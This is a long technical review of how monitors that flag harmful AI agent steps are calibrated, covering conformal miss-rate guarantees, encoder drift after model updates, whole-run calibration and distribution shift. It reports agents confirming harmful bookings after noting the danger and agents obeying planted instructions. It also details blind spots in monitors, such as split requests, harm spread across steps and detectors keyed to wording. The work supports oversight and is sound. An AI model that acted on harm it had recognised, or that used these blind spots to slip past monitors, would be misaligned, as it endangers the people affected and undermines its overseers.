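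Kadadekar measured how much a test can depend on topic by embedding only the user's prompt and trying to predict whether the response was safe. Across two human-labeled datasets, this detector had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83. When the test compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, its AUROC fell to 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that scores well on an ordinary test set may therefore have learned which questions tend to get unsafe answers.

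Vocabulary has a similar effect. Qiu and Li tested their detector on harmless conversations, some of which contained toxic words. When its input was everything the user had written so far, it flagged 45% of the conversations with toxic words and none of the others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports the same weakness in probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

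A detector can also respond to style. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector calibrated on the hidden states (internal activations) of harmless prompts. It flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that used a well-known role-playing formula, but only 27% to 92% of harmful requests without such framing, depending on the language model. A classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks recognised those plain requests from the same hidden states with an AUROC of at least 0.986. So the hidden states contained information about harm, but unusual wording had more influence on the detector's score.

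This makes average distances hard to interpret. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports that the distance between normal and jailbreak prompts in one model's hidden states averaged 0.333, twice the 0.167 average between pairs of normal prompts. Jailbreak prompts are often long and oddly written, so some of that gap may be unrelated to harm.

The company can check for this by choosing harmless examples that match the harmful ones. For each unrequested deletion, it would look for a requested deletion of a similar file. The false-alarm rate on these matched steps shows whether the monitor can tell harm from ordinary work of the same kind. The company should still measure the workload on a random sample of steps, because matched steps are harder than average.

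### Distances in many dimensions

Nearest-neighbour methods also have difficulty when vectors have many coordinates that vary independently, because all the distances between them then tend to be about the same, whatever the vectors represent.

The squared distance between two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the $m$ coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance averages about $\sqrt{2m}$, while its own standard deviation stays close to 1 however large $m$ is. In 300 dimensions, distances are about 24.5, give or take 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 300-dimensional points, no two of which are within 20 of each other. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) calls this effect a loss of relative contrast, meaning that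 a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest.

A little noise can then change which stored example is nearest. Some points also become hubs, which are the nearest neighbours of many others without being especially close to any of them. If one of the company's 200 harmful steps were a hub, it could cause a large share of the false alarms, and reviewers would notice the same example turning up repeatedly.

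Embeddings are less affected than their number of coordinates suggests, because the coordinates don't vary independently. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) cites measurements of 20 to 60 for language models during training. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports that the 768-coordinate embeddings of 3,000 generated variations of each of several medical texts varied in only about 20 dimensions. The formula above gives a standard deviation of 2.6% of the average distance for 768 dimensions, but 16% for 20.

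Even when distances vary little, they can distinguish harmful steps from harmless ones if harmful steps are closer to each other than to harmless steps. For example, if distances between harmful steps are all close to 25 and distances from harmful to harmless steps are all close to 30, a threshold of 27.5 separates them almost perfectly. Having many dimensions makes detection worse when most of them vary for reasons unrelated to harm, because those dimensions add to every distance without separating the groups.

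Experimental results fit this. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors on six data sets. The detector that used average distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the two sets with 30 and 33 dimensions, and between 0.56 and 0.72 on the four with 500 or more. This doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the sets differ in many other ways and some of the higher-dimensional ones may just be harder.

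### Prototypes compared with a trained classifier

Qiu and Li's detector is the recent method most similar to the company's difference score. It compares distances to harmful and harmless cluster centres (prototypes). Qiu and Li tested it against a linear classifier that used the same encoder, on four benchmarks. Two contained single prompts, one contained question-and-answer pairs, and one contained multi-turn jailbreak attempts presented as complete prompts.

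| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Classifier | 94.4% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| | Prototypes | 94.1% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Classifier | 95.5% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| | Prototypes | 95.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| BeaverTailsQA | Classifier | 82.2% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| | Prototypes | 80.5% | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| TomGibbs | Classifier | 95.3% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
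| | Prototypes | 89.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The prototypes nearly matched the classifier on the first two benchmarks but did clearly worse on TomGibbs, whose attacks disguise words with ciphers. The prototypes needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples, because the classifier had its own training set.

Most of the success came from the encoder, which Qiu and Li had fine-tuned on labelled examples to bring texts of the same kind together and push harmful and harmless ones apart. Fine-tuning raised the prototypes' accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points and the classifier's by 4 to 13. Distance depends more on a suitable encoder because it counts every coordinate, whereas a classifier can learn to ignore those unrelated to harm.

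When Qiu and Li trained the encoder further to separate different clusters of harm, the clusters became much tidier, but harmful and harmless texts moved closer together. The prototypes' AUROC on WildGuardMix fell from 0.986 to 0.961.

The detector has no guarantee because Qiu and Li chose its threshold for accuracy. They could easily have added one by ranking the harmful validation scores and taking the threshold from the rank formula, because their validation data were separate from the examples that trained the encoder and formed the prototypes. The guarantee would have covered new texts from the same benchmark, and it would have caused the most false alarms on BeaverTailsQA, where the groups overlap most.

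### Mahalanobis distance

Several other detectors measure the Mahalanobis distance from a whole group of examples. They fit a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary together, and compute

$$d(x)^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Most of them fit the group to harmless data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used the distance from a model's activations on trusted examples as one of its anomaly scores. *Trust The Typical* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe prompts far better than measures that ignore covariance. It also proved results about what its scores can detect, but some of these apply in the limit of unlimited data, so they don't give the company an error rate for 100 calibration steps.

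Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested the approach on misbehaviour by the model itself, such as lying about a failed tool call. They trained a guard model, a language model that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then combined the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance of each conversation's activations from those of safe training conversations. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught an average of 31% across the seven unfamiliar kinds, and the combination caught 38%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include unsafe conversations of a familiar kind.) The catch rate rose most for jailbreaks, from 46% to 65%, but only from zero to 1.8% for insecure code.

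The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that the researchers translated into Swahili, while the guard model flagged none. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined normal, the monitor flagged 7.6%. So a company can quickly fix this kind of false alarm once it knows about it. The method doesn't limit how many harmful conversations the monitor misses, and the 1% comes from the same test conversations that set the threshold.

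Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, do provide a guarantee. They reduce the vectors to at most 32 dimensions, then measure Mahalanobis distance to known attacks, with a separate mean and covariance for each attack method. They use other prompts from the same attack method to convert the distance into a conformal p-value. The guarantee is that a new prompt from a known method has a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

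They use this to notice new attack methods, so a low p-value against every known method counts towards an alarm. The company could instead use the same p-values to raise an alarm whenever a prompt is close enough to any known method to have a p-value above 5%. It would then miss at most 5% of new prompts from each of those methods on average. The p-values don't limit how many harmless prompts would also raise an alarm.

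*TrajGuard* (2026) fits one group to harmless hidden states and another to malicious ones, then draws a boundary that contains 90% of the malicious group. The detector uses this boundary to choose which layers to read. The boundary would have no statistical guarantee as an alarm threshold, because the same examples were used to estimate the mean and covariance and to set the radius.

### Why the encoder must not see the calibration cases

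This kind of reuse can greatly increase the share of harmful steps the monitor misses. Suppose the company fits a mean and covariance to 100 harmful steps in 32 dimensions, then uses the 96th smallest of those same steps' distances as its threshold. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distances average 31.7 for those 100 steps but 48.5 for new harmful steps, and the monitor misses about 60% of new harmful steps instead of 5%.

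The covariance matrix is fitted to these 100 harmful steps, so it gives less weight to distance in directions where they happen to vary more than harmful steps in general. As a result, they are closer to the mean, on average, than new harmful steps are. With 10,000 steps, the two average distances would be almost equal. Qian and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the means and covariances on one set of prompts, fixing everything, and then calibrating on another set.

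A text encoder is a much more flexible version of the same thing. It may have over a hundred million adjustable numbers, whereas a covariance matrix in 32 dimensions has 528. In the extreme case, fine-tuning could move all 200 known harmful steps to a single point. Their leave-one-out distances would then all be zero, and the monitor would miss any new harmful step that wasn't at exactly that point.

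If the company wants to fine-tune the encoder, it has to set aside some harmful steps for training, for example 100 of the 200. The encoder is then fixed with respect to the other 100, so the leave-one-out method works for those. The 100 training steps can stay in the collection as extra reference examples, because the proof still holds when a fixed set of references is added, but the company can't use their scores to set the threshold. If the company also trains on harmless steps, it needs fresh ones to measure false alarms, or the count will probably be too low.

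With so few examples, fine-tuning may not be worth it. On the three larger benchmarks, Qiu and Li adapted their encoder with 6,000 to 7,900 labelled texts. If the company uses an encoder trained on public data about harmful text, it can keep all 200 of its steps for the monitor, as long as none of them are in that public data.

### Artificial drift

The encoder changes when a supplier releases a new version or when the company fine-tunes the model whose activations it reads. New steps are then embedded with the new encoder, but the stored vectors and the threshold still come from the old one.

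Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, 2026) tried to measure the effect on safety classifiers. They embedded 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with two language models. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, then disturbed the test embeddings by increasing amounts without changing the classifier. Before the disturbance, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90. With a disturbance of size 0.028, it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and accuracy fell to 51.7%.

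The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. A company that watched only the average confidence could easily overlook the failure.

However, the disturbance was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They say that a disturbance of size 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree, but in their main formula 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The embeddings have 896 coordinates and length one, so the noise vector has a length of about $0.02\times\sqrt{896}=0.6$, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. At 0.028, the angle is about 40 degrees.

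They also report a collapse when they added the same vector to every embedding. The collapse is hard to explain, because this change should shift all the classifier's scores by about the same amount and leave their order nearly unchanged. In the appendix, they acknowledge that the artificial drift may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

Random drift of this size would be just as damaging to a nearest-neighbour monitor, but the symptom would depend on the score. Suppose a new harmful step has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its nearest stored harmful example, which is a distance of 0.32 for vectors of length one. After noise of length 0.6, the distance is typically about 0.61, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would now miss the step. A harmful-only score would therefore raise fewer alarms than usual, which the company may take for good news.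 A harmless-only score would raise many more alarms, because every new step would be unusually far from the stored harmless examples.

### Real model updates

Results from real updates are more mixed. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a version distilled from a stronger model (trained on its written reasoning). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

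Distillation rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as the noise that had broken Sahoo and colleagues' classifier. The effects probably differed because an update moves the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, while random noise moves each one separately. The angle alone is therefore a poor predictor of damage to a classifier.

The scores shifted even though their order barely changed, so the error rates changed. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

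Other updates also worsen the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four safety-related properties on two models, using 12 kinds of update and several layers. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Drops of this size were most common for probes that detect private information (57% of cases) and least common for probes that detect requests a model should refuse (8%).

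The information had usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a sample of cases. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped vectors. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

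*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations by their positions relative to a set of anchor examples, to make their description change less when the model changes. Probes that used these positions held up better than standard probes when the researchers quantized or fine-tuned the model. A nearest-neighbour monitor already has some of this stability, provided the stored examples also pass through the new model. If an update only rotated the whole space, every distance would stay the same, and the threshold would not need to change.

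### Re-embedding and recalibrating

An update therefore needn't cost the company its labelled examples. With the new encoder fixed, it can rebuild the monitor as follows.

1. Run the original texts of the 200 harmful steps, and of any harmless reference examples, through the new encoder.
2. Recompute the 200 leave-one-out scores and take the 191st smallest as the new threshold.
3. Run a fresh sample of harmless steps through the monitor and count the alarms.

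The second step restores the 5% limit on misses, because the proof holds for the new encoder too. The third step is necessary because the false-alarm rate may have changed a lot. If it has risen a lot, the new encoder separates harmful from harmless content less well, and recalibrating can't fix that.

The company can't re-embed the examples and keep the old threshold, because nothing links that threshold to the new distances. Duan's map doesn't let it keep the old threshold either. The map may restore the ranking, but the old calibration scores came from the old model and the new scores come from mapped vectors, so the two aren't exchangeable. The company would have to pass the harmful examples through the new model and the map as well, and then recalibrate. It would also have to fit the map on other prompts.

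All of this requires the original texts. A company that kept only the vectors, perhaps because the logs contained passwords, can't re-embed its data with the new encoder. A company also has to know that the encoder changed. If a supplier hosts the encoder, the company can check for changes by embedding a few fixed texts every day and comparing the results with stored copies.

How often this matters depends on where the vectors come from. If a separate text encoder reads the agent's outputs, the company can update the agent without changing the vector for any text. An activation monitor uses the agent as the encoder, so fine-tuning the agent changes the vector for every text, including the 200 stored steps. The company then has to run each stored step through the new agent and take the vector from the same layer and position in the text as before.

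Even then, the vectors come from the new agent reading steps that the old agent took. The new agent might never delete those files, and it might do harm in ways the old one didn't. The re-embedded examples can be compared with new steps, but they aren't a sample of the harm the new agent will do. To get that sample, the company has to collect harmful steps from the new agent.

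## Does the guarantee cover a whole conversation or agent run?

So far the limit on misses has applied to a single harmful step. But the company's agent takes many steps on each task, each step depends on earlier ones, and the monitor checks them all. The same is true of a chatbot's replies in a long conversation. In this section, a run is everything the system does in one task or conversation. The limit on misses extends to whole runs with the same threshold if each stored example is the first harmful step of its run. A false-alarm limit for single steps doesn't extend to whole runs, because each extra harmless step is another chance for a false alarm.

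### From one step to a whole run

Feldman and colleagues proved the extension for misses with a short argument.

1. From each harmful run on record, the company stores one vector, that of the first harmful step.
2. Suppose a new run becomes harmful. If it is exchangeable with the recorded runs, its first harmful step is exchangeable with the stored steps. The leave-one-out threshold therefore misses that step with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
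3. If the monitor stays silent for the whole run, it must have stayed silent at the first harmful step.
4. Silence throughout the run therefore can't be more likely than silence at that one step. For a run that becomes harmful,

$$P(\text{no alarm in the run})\;\le\;P(\text{no alarm at the first harmful step})\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The guarantee requires only that the runs be exchangeable with one another. A run can be any length, and its steps can depend on each other.

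Feldman and colleagues assume that a flight ends at its first unsafe state. The argument also works for an agent that continues after doing harm, as long as reviewers can identify the first harmful step. The company shouldn't store the later harmful steps as separate examples, because many would be near copies of the first.

An alarm before the harmful step also counts as a catch, even if it is a false alarm. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of harmless steps, independently, and harm comes at the eleventh step. About 40% of such runs set off a false alarm before the harm. The monitor misses the harm in 5% of the other 60%, so the miss rate for whole runs is only 3%. If a reviewer dismisses an early alarm and switches the monitor off for the rest of the run, the monitor will miss the harm. If it stays on, at least 95% of harmful runs will set off an alarm at the harmful step, assuming the interruption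 doesn't change what the agent does next.

The company can also choose the share of all runs in which it would accept harm without warning, then calculate the miss rate it needs. Suppose its 10,000 weekly steps make up 500 runs of 20 steps, and 20 of those runs (4%) become harmful. To keep harm without warning to 1 run in 1,000, it needs a miss rate of at most 0.1%/4%, or 2.5%. With 200 examples, that means using the 196th smallest leave-one-out distance instead of the 191st. This assumes that the share of harmful runs stays at 4%.

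### Alarms before the harm

An alarm at the first harmful step may come too late if the agent has already sent the email. The company can have the monitor check each action before the agent carries it out, or it can store an earlier step from each harmful run. The proof works for any step that reviewers mark by a consistent rule, and the guarantee then limits the share of harmful runs with no alarm by that step.

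The flight-testing monitor described earlier had to raise its alarm a quarter of a second before a run became unsafe, so Feldman and colleagues took each stored example from that point in a past unsafe run. They embedded each example with the forecasting model, so the monitor compared predicted states with other predicted states.

This set-up suits the run-level argument well. The aircraft's unknown properties stay the same during a run, so successive readings depend heavily on one another, but the simulator draws new properties for each run. In one plotted unsafe run, the conformal p-value peaked about a quarter of a second before the failure. In a safe run, it stayed at its lowest possible value. Forecasting also helped with a simpler score, as calibrating on the predicted sideways acceleration gave fewer false alarms than calibrating on the current acceleration.

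The test covered one manoeuvre with a simple, linear model of the aircraft, whose behaviour is easy to forecast a quarter of a second ahead. An agent's next action is harder to predict. The company could store the activation vector from the step before each harmful action, but that step may look much like ordinary work, which would raise the threshold and cause more false alarms.

### Runs without a clear first step

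Unlike a drone crash, harm done by an agent may not happen at a definite moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe an agent that drafts a phishing email, sends it some messages later, and much later forwards the stolen passwords. They label the harm as a window, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that completes the goal. The median window is 2 messages long when the harm comes from an instruction planted in a tool result, and 10 when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. All the monitors they tested were poor at raising their first alarm inside the window when the request was split.

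People can agree on the harmful step when it is distinct enough. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 agent runs, averaging 24 steps each, with 978 risky steps in total. Trained evaluators scored about 90 out of 100 at locating these steps, and the best language model scored about 60. Missed and wrongly marked steps both lower the score, and an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. But the researchers made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three errors into safe runs, and they kept only the synthetic runs that all three annotators accepted, so real logs are probably harder to label.

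Research on agents that fail at their tasks, rather than cause harm, suggests the same. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators mark the critical error in each run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 on one benchmark but 0.67 on longer coding runs, even after the researchers dropped those where no two annotators agreed.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether failed agent runs have a decisive step. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from points along each run, and recorded how often it still succeeded. A single step accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success in 17 runs, while the loss was gradual in the other 30. Language models that read the transcripts and marked the first mistake rarely found the decisive step, and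 the chance of success didn't fall at two-thirds of the steps they marked.

The guarantee still holds when reviewers disagree about which step was the first harmful one, provided the same reviewers would mark a step in the new run in the same way. That step is then exchangeable with the stored ones, and the monitor misses at most 5% of runs on average. But the marked step may come after the damage, or look so ordinary that the threshold has to be large. If the company left out runs in which reviewers couldn't agree on a step, the 5% would apply only to runs in which they can agree.

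### Harm that no single step contains

Sometimes reviewers can identify the harmful step, but the step looks harmless by itself. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks of this kind in *SEAM*. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The request is harmless by itself, and so are the two relevant pages. One gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and the other records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

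To check that no single screen revealed the harm, Zhou and colleagues asked a language model whether it was safe to proceed. Given all the pages, the model scored 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, at separating harmful tasks from otherwise identical safe ones. Given only the client's page or only the spa's page, it scored 0 on average.

The harmful step here is clearly the click that confirms the booking. The company could store 200 of these harmful clicks and calibrate as before, and its monitor would still miss at most 5% of harmful runs on average. But if the encoder receives only the current screen, harmful and harmless confirmations will have almost the same vectors, so the monitor will also flag about 95% of harmless bookings.

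An encoder that reads the whole history could do better. General-purpose agents built on open-weight and leading commercial models completed the harmful task in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, even though they recognised the danger when asked about the same pages. When Zhou and colleagues let the models reason first, the models often wrote down the conflict and then confirmed anyway. So the agent's reasoning, and probably its activations, can contain information that the screen lacks. The proprietary models were much more cautious, but several also left many safe tasks unfinished.

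*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe while every turn stays below the threshold. *TRACE* (2026) identifies three difficulties with longer runs: only a few steps may carry evidence of risk, the consequences may appear much later, and safe steps may be dangerous in combination. Embedding the history up to each step addresses the third, but it can make the first worse because one revealing step has less influence on the vector of a long text. Wang and colleagues also found that partial histories are harder to judge than complete ones. The best model's detection score was 80 out of 100 on whole runs, but 64 on a mix of partial safe runs and unsafe runs cut off just after the first risky action.

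### Calibrating misses on whole runs

The company can avoid choosing a first harmful step for calibration by giving each run a single score, that of its most suspicious step. This still fits the nearest-neighbour proof. Let $x_i$ be the stored step from harmful run $i$, and let $z_1,\dots,z_T$ be the steps of another run, up to the last point at which stopping it would have prevented the damage. The distance from run $i$ to that run is

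$$D_i=\min_{t\le T} d(x_i,z_t).$$

The run's score is the smallest $D_i$ over all the known harmful runs. The proof doesn't require a symmetric distance, so the company can leave out each harmful run in turn, score it against the other 199, and use the 191st smallest result as the threshold. If a new harmful run is exchangeable with the known ones, there is at least a 95% probability that it will set off an alarm while it can still be stopped.

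The guarantee no longer depends on choosing the right step to store. A poor choice only makes the search less precise. Reviewers still have to agree on which runs were harmful and when it became too late to stop them. That moment is probably easier to identify than the start of the harm, because it is often a single tool call, such as the one that sends an email. The company also has to keep and embed every step of its 200 harmful runs, not just one from each.

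The threshold can be smaller than before, because the most suspicious step in a run is always at least as close to known harm as the marked one. But some runs in the calibration set may count as caught only because a harmless early step raised an alarm. If reviewers dismiss those alarms, the company no longer has a 95% guarantee of catching the harmful step. The previous threshold is safer where reviewers can find the first harmful step.

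### How false alarms build up

If a monitor flags each harmless step with probability $p$, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of $n$ harmless steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=5\%$, this is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. In the company's week of 20-step runs, the monitor would therefore interrupt somebody in nearly two-thirds of harmless runs. Even if it flagged only 2% of harmless steps, it would interrupt somebody in a third of harmless runs.

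Real steps aren't independent, so the chance of an alarm during a whole run depends on how the steps' alarms overlap. According to Gao, that chance is at least $p$ and at most $np$. For ten steps at 5% each, it could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever occur in the same run. The company can't find out where in that range it is by testing separate steps, however many it tests.

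One cautious solution is to divide the false-alarm limit by the number of steps. For at most a 5% chance of any false alarm over 20 steps, each step gets a limit of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 harmless calibration steps. This works however the steps depend on each other, but the company has to know the maximum run length in advance, and the limit is stricter than necessary if false alarms tend to occur in the same runs.

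Calibrating on whole runs is usually better. The company takes 100 harmless runs, records the lowest distance to known harm in each, and raises an alarm only when a step's distance is below the fifth smallest of these 100 distances. By the rank argument, a new harmless run sets off an alarm with probability at most 5/101. The lowest distance in each run already accounts for the number of steps and their dependence. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) found a similar advantage in a robot monitor. The error margin hardly grew with the length of the period when the monitor combined predictions over time before calibration instead of after.

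The guarantee assumes that future runs have the same mix of lengths as the calibration runs. If the agent moves from 20-step tasks to 200-step tasks, false alarms will probably rise even if the individual steps look the same.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run, which helps when a robot's scores drift as a task goes on. It calibrates the whole threshold curve on complete successful runs, so the limit still applies to the whole run. The guarantee holds only approximately on tasks absent from the calibration data, according to the paper.

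A low false-alarm limit can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for 48 trained monitors, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of runs, and 25 of them raised no alert on any test run. Their scores had only a few levels, and successful runs reached the most suspicious level so often that alerting only at that level would still have exceeded the limit. Distances rarely tie, but the company's monitor could have a similar problem. If more than 5% of harmless runs include a deletion almost identical to a stored harmful one, the distance threshold will be close to zero.

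### One threshold on a verifier's scores

The language-model monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold, which they calibrated on whole runs. The scores are a verifier's estimates of how likely the output is to be safe or correct. The same calibration works for distances because it uses only the lowest score in each run, and a low value is suspicious in both cases. If the company fixes its reference examples beforehand, it can replace the verifier's score with the distance and set the threshold in the same way.

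They compared this monitor with the sequential test in *E-valuator* (2025), which computes how many times more likely all the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. If the calculation uses the true probabilities, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a successful run, however long the run is. In practice, the test has to estimate the ratio from calibration data. A second version sets its threshold from the highest ratios in additional successful runs.

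The mathematics test covered two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The fixed thresholds kept false alarms within their limits for both models. The first version of the sequential test exceeded its limit for Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The sequential tests generally caught at least as many wrong solutions as the fixed thresholds, but much later. The fixed thresholds caught them about halfway through on average. The average timings include only the solutions that each monitor caught, so part of the difference in timing may come from catching different ones.

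For harmful content, the researchers used one dataset of single replies, checked token by token, and one of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. False alarms again stayed within their limits, but detection differed:

| Data | Source of the score | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies (FineHarm) | a small model trained on this dataset to spot harm token by token | nearly all |
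| Conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | below 80% |

The datasets differ in more than the verifier, so we can't tell from the table how much the special training helped. Schirmer and colleagues made a more direct comparison on the same mathematics problems. They replaced the verifier with the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any word fragment in each step, which takes almost no computation. With 30% false alarms allowed, the monitors caught about half of the wrong solutions using this score and more than 90% using the verifier. The guarantee held for both scores, as it did for all the embeddings in the drone tests.

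The researchers also calibrated for misses, which is closer to the company's aim, but only on the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed at its target, but strict targets caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. Claude's mistakes may be harder to recognise. It also makes fewer of them, which leaves fewer examples for calibration, so the threshold has to be set more cautiously. Claude's higher share of correct solutions doesn't directly explain the difference, because the false-alarm rate counts only correct solutions.

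Schirmer and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they knew of no other language-model monitor with a guaranteed miss rate. *Learn then Bet* (November 2026) proved bounds on both missed detections and false interventions for agent runs, using the same runs to both train and calibrate the monitor.

### Gao's audit of four activation monitors

Gao tested whether monitors that rank cases accurately also work as alarms, by setting thresholds to limit false alarms to 5% or 10% with 95% confidence and measuring how many positive cases the monitors caught. The table shows results for the monitors that combined activations with features of the visible text.

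| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | the request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | the model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | the agent will carry out a planted instruction | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

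The four settings have different targets, and only AgentDojo concerns harm by an agent. The monitors are trained classifiers, not nearest-neighbour searches, but their thresholds fell short in three ways that could just as easily affect a threshold on distance.

The first was a shortage of data. In ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 independent harmless task templates were too few to set a threshold even at 10%. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, false or correct. A company that looked only at the false-alarm rate could mistake this for success. More calibration tasks would allow a threshold but wouldn't ensure that the monitor caught much.

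In the Models Under Pressure and LASR settings, false alarms stayed within the set limits, but the monitors missed between 22% and 36% of positive cases. For LASR at the 5% limit, the main problem was that harmful and harmless requests had overlapping scores. The calibration set had 372 harmless requests, and when Gao removed the safety margin from the activation monitor's 5% threshold, detection rose only to 74.8%. More calibration data can bring the threshold closer to its ideal position, but it can't separate cases whose scores overlap.

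AUROC can hide this because it averages over all thresholds. Gao retrained the LASR activation monitor to focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of positive cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made detection worse at the 5% limit. Gao tried it after seeing the test results, so this is only an illustration.

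AgentDojo had the most serious problems. The monitor mentioned earlier that caught none of 38 positive cases had an AUROC of 0.92, but that figure measures how well it ranked single attempts at a task. Gao counted alarms over ten attempts at each task, so the threshold had to be above nearly all the highest scores from safe attempts. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only the visible text caught 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per task, but 2 of 38 with ten, even though Gao recalibrated it for each number of attempts. The company would have the same problem if its agent automatically retried failed tasks, because every retry adds steps to the same run.

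Those low detection rates come mainly from overlap. The false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, above the 10% limit, probably come from the difference between calibration and test tasks. The 100 calibration cases were enough for that limit, and Gao had calibrated on the highest score in each set of attempts, so neither sample size nor repeated attempts explains the high rates. A threshold that limited misses would also depend on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the company's new harmful runs differ from the recorded ones, calibrating on whole runs won't keep the miss rate at 5%.

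## How much protection is lost when new harms differ from the known ones?

Suppose the company's agent starts paying suppliers, while its 200 stored harmful steps all come from file and email work. New harmful steps are no longer exchangeable with the stored ones, so the 5% limit on misses no longer applies. The company can still calculate a looser limit on misses if it knows how much the harm has changed, but it can't measure that change from the stored examples.

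### Only harm beyond the threshold counts

Once the company has calibrated its monitor, the threshold $r$ is a fixed number. Whatever changes afterwards,

$$\text{coverage after the shift}=P_{\text{new}}\big(s(x)\le r\big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of the harmful steps that the agent now takes. As Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out, any kind of shift affects a conformal method only through the scores.

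Many changes therefore don't reduce coverage. If harmful steps become ten times as common but are otherwise the same, the miss rate stays the same. If only the harmless work changes, the miss rate won't rise, though the false-alarm rate may. If the new harmful steps are closer to the stored examples than the old ones were, the monitor misses fewer of them.

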